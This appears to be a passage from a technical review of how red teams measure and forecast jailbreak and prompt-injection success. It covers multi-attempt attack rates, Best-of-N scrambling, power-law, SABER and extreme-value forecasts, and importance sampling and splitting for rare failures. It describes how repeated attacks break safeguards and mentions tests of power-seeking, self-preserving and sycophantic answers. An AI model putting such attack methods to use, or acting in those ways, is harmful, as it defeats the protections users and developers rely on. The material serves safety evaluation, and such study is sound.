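A single-attempt success rate is compatible with a wide range of results over several attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. This small drop in the score corresponds to an increase of about 18-fold in the share of successful attacks, from 0.2% to 3.7%. At a single-attempt rate of 3.7%, anywhere from 3.7% to 43% of scenarios could break within 15 attempts.

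Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse raise the same problem for newer models. They test jailbreaks rather than prompt injections and report the chance of a break in one attempt. On the chemical benchmark, Gray Swan lists 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. The corresponding ranges for 15 attempts are 1.4% to 19% and 5.7% to 59%. These ranges overlap, so the ranking at one attempt might not hold at 15.

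Most of these figures are reported without the information needed to calculate a confidence interval. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its results on fixed jailbreak prompts, but its text omits them for the injection rates. It states that Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,810 attacks, but the rate is an average over scenarios, so the interval depends mainly on the number of scenarios. With 50 scenarios, a rate of 8.5% would have a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 20%, and with 500, from about 6% to 11%.

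Opus 4.8 was tested in 129 browser environments, according to VentureBeat. No attacks succeeded with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. If each environment counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the share of environments that the same attacker would break is 2.3%. Opus 4.6 had no failures in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but the corresponding bound depends on how the attempts were organised. It would be 1.5% per attempt if all 200 were independent, but 26% per campaign if they were ten adaptive campaigns of 20 attempts each.

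Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about ten weeks after the GPT-6 card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. The September figures therefore may not apply to the newer model.

### Checking that attempts differ

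An ASR@100 is meaningful only if the 100 attempts are really separate. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs were not, because their code disguise always turned a given request into the same prompt and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Apart from small differences caused by server batching, each set of 100 attempts was one attempt repeated. All the stored responses were genuine, so inspecting them did not reveal the problem. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran the experiments.

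For attempts to differ, either the attack must vary the prompt or the model or its defence must sample at random. Zhang and colleagues propose a quick check:

1. For each request, count the distinct responses among its N attempts.
2. Take the median of these counts over all requests.
3. Divide it by N.

In their main repaired experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. They treat a low value as a warning rather than an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same stock refusal each time.

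The check can also miss the problem it is meant to find, because it compares whole responses. Long responses can differ in a few late words even if the decision to refuse or comply never varies. The 1,000 Feynman answers that Thinking Machines Lab collected at temperature zero had a ratio of 0.08, which the check would flag. But longer answers would have had more chances to diverge after their identical openings, which could have raised the ratio without giving an attacker any new chance of success. Counting distinct openings, such as the first 20 tokens, would help catch this.

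Raising the temperature is the right fix only if the deployed system also samples at random. If a product runs at temperature zero, an attacker gains almost nothing by repeating an identical prompt, so the tester should instead vary the wording of the attack, as a real attacker would.

Attempts that pass the check may still all fail or all succeed on a given prompt. This is expected when the elicitation probability is close to 0 or 1, and the estimator accounts for it.

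### Consistency across agent runs

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used twelve metrics and two benchmarks to study how reliably agents behave when nobody is attacking them. They ran each task several times under the same conditions and recorded whether the agent reached the same outcome, took similar actions in a similar order, and varied in its use of time, money and tools. They also made tools fail, rearranged data and reworded instructions. Finally, they compared the agents' stated confidence with their results and used a language model to check for violations of set rules.

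Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, which improved little as models became more accurate. They describe this plateau as industry-wide because the leading developers' models had similar scores, and they say consistency and predictability most need work. But consistency of outcomes across repeated runs makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so the score's slow improvement doesn't by itself show that outcomes stayed erratic.

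The outcome score for a task, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, translates into agreement between runs. Two runs of the same task end the same way with probability (1 + score)/2, so a score of 0.6 means 80% agreement. With few runs, however, the measured score is too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over K runs it averages 1/K, or 0.2 for five runs, because chance moves the observed share of successes away from one half. For K runs per task, the corrected score is

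(K × measured score − 1) / (K − 1)

The correction turns a measured 0.6 over five runs into 0.5. Without it, an agent can appear more consistent simply because its testers ran each task fewer times.

For a red team, the more serious limitation is that rare failures hardly affect the score. If "success" means avoiding harm, an agent that takes a harmful action in 1% of runs on every task scores 0.96, even though it has a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action in 100 runs of a task. An agent that takes the harmful action in every run scores a perfect 1.

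Rabanser and colleagues track rule violations in a separate safety score, calculated as

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The safety score is kept out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but catastrophic behaviour. But the safety score is also an average. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99. To tell them apart, a reader needs the violation rate at each level of severity and the number of runs behind it.

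## Forecasting risk beyond the number of attempts tested

A red team that makes 100 attempts at each request can estimate ASR@k, the share of requests that break within k attempts, only up to k = 100, but an attacker may make 10,000 attempts. Similarly, a company may test 1,000 prompts before release and receive a million afterwards. Without more testing, the tester has to forecast the risk in both cases, using different methods. In the first case, the tester predicts how many of the same requests will eventually break with more attempts. In the second, the tester predicts how dangerous the worst of many untried prompts will be.

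### More attempts: the power law

The first widely used forecast came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack scrambles letters and capitals at random and resends the request until a response is harmful. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 41% of 159 HarmBench requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Across most models, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

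−ln(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b)

This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line through Claude's two results has b = 0.28 and gives an ASR@1,000 of 62%.

To test the forecast, Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to 1,000 attempts per request and predicted the result at 10,000 attempts for text attacks and 7,200 for image and audio attacks. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for image and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

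For two models, the observed curve flattened at large k as an artefact of grading. The attack on a request stopped as soon as the automatic grader flagged a response. When people later overturned the flag, the request counted as unbroken, although it had not received all its attempts. A team that reviews flags by hand should resume the attack after each false alarm.

### Where the power law comes from

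For a single prompt with elicitation probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail to elicit the behavior is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k rather than as a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual prompts behave this way and showed how the average can still follow a power law. The easy prompts break first, so progress slows as the remaining ones get harder. For example, if elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of unbroken prompts after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000.

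They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The forecast therefore depends on the prompts that have almost never failed so far, which the tester knows least about. If no prompt has a probability close to zero, the success rate rises faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is why Llama 3 8B, for which every prompt broke within the attempts allowed, departed from the pattern in the data from Hughes and colleagues.

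Forecasters can fit the distribution of elicitation probabilities instead of the curve. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts is then treated as having a probability between 0 and about 1%, rather than exactly zero. On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method reduced the relative error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

### The SABER estimator

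Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the idea into a formula, which they call SABER. They assume that elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The expected share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is then

1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

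where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. This is the same beta-binomial model that testers use to correct for related trials. When k is large, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), while the first doesn't depend on k. Dividing the expression for k attempts by the one for the n attempts actually made removes the first bracket:

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

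To use this "anchored" form, a tester makes n attempts at every request, counts the successes for each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Suppose ASR@100 is 30% and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.7 × (100/1,000)^0.3 = 1 − 0.7 × 0.501 = 65%

A larger α means the success rate rises faster. (One sentence in the paper reverses this by mistake.) If the standard error of α is 0.03, the 95% interval for the forecast is 60% to 69%. That interval assumes the measured 30% is exact and the beta distribution is correct, so the real uncertainty is larger. If no request has broken, the data can't determine α and the method gives no useful forecast.

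The formula can also estimate how many attempts it takes to break a given share of requests. In the example, breaking 90% would take about 66,000 attempts. But the same standard error for α gives a range from 23,000 to 319,000, because small changes in α have a large effect on this estimate.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two graders. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations and used SABER to estimate ASR@1,000 from 100 of those attempts. Its mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k. The baseline treats a request with no observed successes as unbreakable, but a request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts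 and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The test was easier than forecasting for a well-defended model would be. The true ASR@1,000 was at least 72% in all 12 combinations and above 97% in half of them, which left little room for error. The largest miss was 6 points, for letter scrambling against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high.

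The experiments also showed that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, was more effective than letter scrambling on a single attempt. The fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for letter scrambling. By 15 attempts, letter scrambling was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted values of α were 0.37 for letter scrambling and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. A red team that chooses an attack by comparing single attempts could therefore choose the wrong one for estimating the risk from a persistent attacker.

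A beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never breaks, so the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π. But after 100 attempts, an unbreakable request looks the same as one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent. Most of these experiments use an attack that adds random noise to the numerical form in which a model receives the prompt. For two small Qwen2.5 models and 400 AdvBench prompts, Biroli fitted a statistical model to 100 noisy versions of each prompt and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 versions.

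In this model, the logarithm of the elicitation probability is roughly normally distributed across prompts. This distribution has fewer prompts with probabilities very close to zero than a beta distribution, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with the HarmBench grader, the measured exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of unbroken prompts by 26% at an exponent of 0.13 and by 78% at an exponent of 0.65.

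A rising exponent would explain why the earlier forecasts tended to be too low, since an exponent estimated from the first 100 attempts would be smaller than the exponent over later attempts. In the worked example, an average exponent of 0.4 between 100 and 1,000 attempts would raise the forecast from 65% to 72%.

Across three sets of harm labels, Biroli compared forecasts of the unbroken share between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2 for the new model, 1.3 to 2 for the beta model and 1.4 to 20 for a power law. On the smaller Qwen model, the new and beta models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The beta model is therefore reasonable for a modest extrapolation, but a forecast for a hundred times as many attempts as were tested depends heavily on which distribution the tester assumes.

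The evidence against a fixed exponent is stronger than the evidence for Biroli's replacement. The long forecasts cover two small open models and an attack that requires access to their internals. Biroli also tried letter scrambling, and the replacement fitted well, but only up to 100 versions per prompt.

Earlier in 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported that the power law gives way to exponential behaviour at large k. Biroli's second argument is that this apparent change comes from the limited number of prompts in a test set. The average over P prompts is a sum of P exponential curves. Once every prompt except the hardest has almost certainly broken, the unbroken share falls as (1 − p)^k / P. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the prompts, the change came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. A tester who sees the curve bend in this way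 has probably run out of hard prompts and can't conclude that the model's defences are collapsing.

Grading errors matter most for the hardest prompts. For the 20 hardest, a manual audit checked 97 responses that one grader had flagged but the HarmBench grader had not, and found only 2 harmful. Biroli estimates that the first grader wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to these prompts. At that rate, a prompt that never produces a harmful response has a 76% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts. Before extrapolating to more attempts, a red team should therefore have people check the flagged responses to the prompts that were flagged least often.

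### More prompts: forecasting the worst one

Jones and colleagues address the second gap. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and they use the most dangerous test prompts to predict how dangerous the worst deployment prompt will be.

Their method needs the elicitation probability of each test prompt, even if it is far too small to produce a failure in the test. In most of their experiments, they used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed from its token probabilities without any sampling. They convert each probability p to a score:

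ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the largest values from many distributions follow a Gumbel distribution. If the scores behave this way, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high values of ψ. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

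On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴, a level reached by roughly one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, reached by roughly one in 100. A line through just these two points shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast probability for the worst prompt is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. If the highest probability in the test had been 10^(−4.5), the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity to a single prompt but doesn't remove it.

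Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the line gives about one prompt in 51,000.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each deployment prompt once. It equals 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), and Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing probabilities from the test results and, for the rarest prompts, from the line.

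Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, because small probabilities add up over many prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A second set of experiments tested whether a developer's standing instructions to a model, called system prompts, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

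| Forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Error, tail line | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | – | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | – | 1.05 | 4.1 |

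In the misuse experiments, 72% of forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, but that figure doesn't apply to smaller test sets.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The tail line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. The tail line also did so in 24% of the forecasts for individual questions about misaligned actions.

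Most of the misuse results concern one exact sentence or a keyword within it, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword. With up to 10,000 deployment prompts, forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when using the highest probability in the test set. Counting keywords in sampled responses doesn't need access to token probabilities, which outside testers often lack, but it takes many more responses.

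A red team can also use the forecasts to choose which attacker model to spend its budget on. Jones and colleagues compared many queries from a cheap attacker model with fewer queries from a more expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

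### When the tail line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into parts, one of which is random variation in the highest test scores. On average, this variation raises a forecast made from ten scores. That upward bias is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found, but it is not a safety margin, because two other errors can outweigh it.

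The first is that the true tail may curve away from the line, as it does for normal, log-normal and many other distributions. If high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast is too low. The second is that the test set may miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line in the worked example would still predict a worst case of 1.7%, but the true figure would be at least 50%.

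Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. They chose that example to show a large error, but it extrapolates only about eightfold. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse prompts for each topic from a single instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real traffic. A forecast for a live service therefore deserves less trust than the original results suggest.

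Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model itself so that its highest risk scores fall on a line. In a password-guarding game and a simple simulated world with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. No one has yet shown that a model trained this way would also be predictable under attacks unlike those in its training.

### Checking a forecast on held-out data

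A red team can test either kind of forecast on data it already has. With 1,000 attempts per request, it can fit the forecasting model to 100 of them and compare the forecast for 1,000 with the observed result. It should also check whether the exponent is rising. Suppose 90% of requests are unbroken after 10 attempts, 70% after 100 and 35% after 1,000. The exponent is 0.11 over the first tenfold increase and 0.30 over the second. A forecast made at 100 attempts with the first exponent would have put ASR@1,000 at 46%, but the true figure was 65%. A forecast for 10,000 attempts that keeps the exponent at 0.30 may also be too low, because the exponent may keep rising.

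If the claim covers requests outside the test set, the team should also fit the model to half of the requests and predict the results for the other half. Biroli did this 20 times with random halves. With the two stricter sets of labels, the new model's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, and the beta model's were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

The team can test its forecasts about new prompts by fitting the line to a small part of its prompts and treating the rest as the deployment. One split tests several forecasts at once, because the highest of 10,000 held-out scores should be close to the forecast for one prompt in 10,000, the tenth highest close to the forecast for one in 1,000, and so on. Repeating the split many times shows how often the forecast is too low and by how much.

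Validating a forecast for many more queries requires a held-out set much larger than the set used to fit it. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to 7,725 queries, fitting on 30% and treating the other 70% as the deployment. Because the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the fitted set, this test can expose a poor fit but can't validate a forecast for 100 times as many queries. When a dataset contains many rewordings of each query, as theirs does, all rewordings of a query should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out prompts are close copies of those used for the fit, and the forecast looks more accurate than it is.

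A successful check supports the forecast only over the range it covered. A team that has validated a line from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 still has to assume the line continues to a billion. The check also can't reveal kinds of prompts missing from both parts of the data. To look for those, a team needs new sources of prompts, such as other attackers or real traffic.

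## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

To compare two models that both passed without a failure, or to predict how many failures a service will have, testers need an estimate of the failure rate as well as an upper bound. Plain sampling makes that expensive. After n independent trials at a true failure rate p, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of p, is

√[(1 − p) / (np)]

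Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 999,900 trials, which would contain about 100 failures. When the failure rate p is small, an estimate this precise takes about 100/p trials, while showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below p takes about 3/p trials with no failures. Rare-event methods are designed to reach the same precision with fewer trials. Most of them make failures more common in the test and then correct the result.

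### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws trials from a *proposal*, a distribution Q in which failures are more common than in the original distribution P.

1. Draw n trials from Q and grade them.
2. Give each failing trial x the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how much more or less likely the trial is under the original distribution.
3. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

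This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original distribution can. The proposal produces a failing trial x with probability Q(x), and the trial adds w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so x contributes Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) on average. Summing over all possible failures gives p.

The precision depends on how much the weights vary. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − p²]

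where the sum runs over all failures. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the proposal fails 10% of the time, and every failure has the same weight, 0.001. The estimate is then 0.001 times the share of trials that fail, and 900 trials give a standard error of 10%. Plain sampling would need over 1,000 times as many.

In practice, the weights are far from equal, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios and small differences compound. If the original model makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely than the proposal does, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

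Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three small models with one to four layers. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

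Two of Wu and Hilton's four estimators were importance samplers that searched for inputs likely to produce the target token. The other two recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to activations that would produce the token. One of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue extrapolation, because an importance sampler is likely to return zero if its search finds no input that triggers the behaviour.

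### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would equal p and the variance would be zero, but building it requires knowing all the failures already. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match within a family of proposals that testers can sample from:

1. Draw trials from a starting proposal and keep the failures.
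2. Give each failure its weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).
3. Choose the member of the family, Q_θ, that maximises Σ w(x) × log Q_θ(x) over those failures.
4. Draw new trials from that proposal and repeat.

When prompts come from a template with blanks and the proposal fills each blank independently, step 3 only requires setting the new probability of each value for a blank to that value's weighted share of the failures.

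*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to nine templates for maths word problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. The largest reduction in trials was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, where the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer trials.

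The 156-fold saving is an outlier. No other combination of model and template gained more than about 17-fold, and some gained nothing. A trial counted as a failure only if a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones. The 156-fold saving came with votes of 16 answers. With votes of four, the same model and template gained at most 1.3-fold. A red team usually counts a single harmful answer as a failure, so it should expect savings closer to 1.3-fold.

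Even when failures are highly concentrated, the cross-entropy rule may not reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a blank has 100 equally likely values, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and one value accounts for 80% of the failures. The rule gives that value 80% of the trials, which makes failures 64 times as common. But the estimate is no more precise, because the remaining failures now turn up less often and have weights of about 5. If the one value accounted for all the failures, the rule would reduce the number of trials needed about a hundredfold.

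Kim and colleagues used defensive mixing to stop weights from becoming very large. This method draws a fixed share λ of the trials from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, or 10 if λ is 10%. They also repeated each estimate 100 times to check how often its 99% interval contained the true rate. They calculated savings only from settings that passed this check, which testers can't run if they don't know the true rate.

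### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They sample from a proposal model, a version of the target model altered to refuse less often. The proposal has three settings: the strength of the alteration, how much of the original model's token probabilities to mix in, and the point in the response at which the original model takes over. The last setting limits the variation in the importance weights because every token after the switch has a probability ratio of exactly 1.

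The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries to choose one combination of settings, then applied it to all of them. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts, using 20 prompts for each behaviour. The method did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size in these tests.

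The accuracy comparison leaves out queries that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 plain samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that excludes 82% of the queries, the ones that most need a rare-event method. For one query, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. Ten thousand plain samples without a harmful answer can show only that the probability is below 0.03%, a limit 60 million times higher than the estimate. The estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the altered model missed most of the ways Phi-4 fails.

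### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

The main danger of importance sampling is that the proposal distribution can make one kind of failure common while leaving another too rare to sample. Suppose a model gives harmful instructions as a plain list in 2 of every 100,000 responses and inside a story in 8 of every 100,000, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The proposal raises the rate of harmful lists to 10% but leaves the rate of harmful stories unchanged.

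A run of 900 trials has a 93% chance of producing no harmful stories. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate, with a reported standard error of only 10%. In most of the other runs, a single harmful story with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 11 times the true rate. Almost no single run gives an estimate close to the true rate, even though the estimates average out to it over many runs.

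Defensive mixing doesn't solve this. With λ at 10%, only about 90 of the 900 trials come from the original model, and together they have less than a 1% chance of including a harmful story.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into both errors. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code and estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. Their proposal reverses the effect of the training. If M is an earlier version of the model and N is the version after more training, they sample each token from

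log probability = log M + α × (log M − log N) + a constant

At α = −1 this is the trained version N, at α = 0 it is M, and at higher values insecure code becomes more common.

The same samples also allow a second estimate that needs no weights. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line in α, so testers can measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line back to the real model. An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, fits the line to measurements at several values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues need only one value, α*. They get the slope by averaging, over the sampled failures, how fast the log probability of each one changes with α. The forecast for another value β is

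rate at β = rate at α* × exp[(β − α*) × slope]

Suppose 12% of responses fail at α* = 4.5 and the slope is 1.6. The forecast failure rate for the trained model, at β = −1, is then 1.8 in 100,000. If the slope were 10% higher, the forecast would be lower by a factor of 2.4.

The table shows five of the 12 estimates for whole functions. The CWE numbers refer to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and "overlap" is the share of the real model's failures whose code also appeared among the proposal's failures. The last two columns give each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate.

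| Task | Measured rate | Overlap | Importance sampling | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-329, later version | 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| CWE-502, step 8 of training | 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| CWE-502, step 9 of training | 0.008% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| CWE-329, earlier version | 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| CWE-400, later version | 0.019% | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was about 1% of the measured rate, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of that rate. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight raised the estimate to 11 times the measured rate. Where the overlap was high, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation.

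For 37 of the 41 targets, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate. Each estimate used 1,024 graded responses, plus a larger ungraded scan to choose α*. Every target produced at least five failures in direct sampling, and all were coding tasks on one model. For rarer failures, testers have to assume that the linear trend continues.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Engineers also know it as subset simulation, the name Au and Beck used in a 2001 paper on structural failures. It needs a score S that rises as a trial gets closer to failure. With thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K, where the last threshold is failure itself,

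p = P(S ≥ s₁) × P(S ≥ s₂ | S ≥ s₁) × … × P(S ≥ s_K | S ≥ s_(K−1))

A failure rate of one in a million can therefore be the product of six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10:

1. Run N trials and set the first threshold so that a tenth of them exceed it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N again.
3. Vary the copies at random, keeping only changes that stay above the threshold and follow the original distribution.
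4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

If the copies behaved like independent draws, about 5,400 trials per stage, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million trials for plain sampling. In practice, copies of the same survivor resemble one another, so the reduction in trials is smaller.

Splitting needs a graded score, because with only a pass or fail result, all trials look equally safe until one fails. The score also has to predict failure. If a model tends to fail on trials that look safe until the last moment, the early stages will discard most of the partial trials that would have led to failure.

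*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to responses while the model is still writing them. Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method might copy those two until there are 100, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thin the other 998 to 900, which share the remaining weight of 0.998. The original model then continues all of them. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the total weight of the responses that turn out harmful. Poor choices about which responses to copy make this estimate less precise but do not bias it.

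Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping partial responses on one story prompt, for which a small model wrote toxic text about once in 80,000 responses. Random groups made the method 0.18 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity grader's score raised this to 0.38, still below plain sampling, because the opening of a response is a poor predictor of how it will end. The best version used the model's internal representations early on and the grader's score later, and was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, but its standard deviation between runs was still larger than the rate being estimated. Their results for Angell and colleagues' method on the same prompt imply that it was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling.

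Another experiment tested splitting on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. On disinformation requests, the model failed 2.6% of the time, and splitting's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Plain sampling would have had about 0.50. On requests about illegal goods, the model failed 0.25% of the time, and splitting was more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points against about 0.16 for plain sampling. Splitting is therefore worth the extra effort only when failures are rare.

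The weighted samples also remain usable if testers later widen the definition of harm, since they all come from the original model. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. The reused estimates from their method were within 15% of the new rate, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. Its proposal had targeted the old definition and rarely produced the milder cases.

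### Milestones for agents

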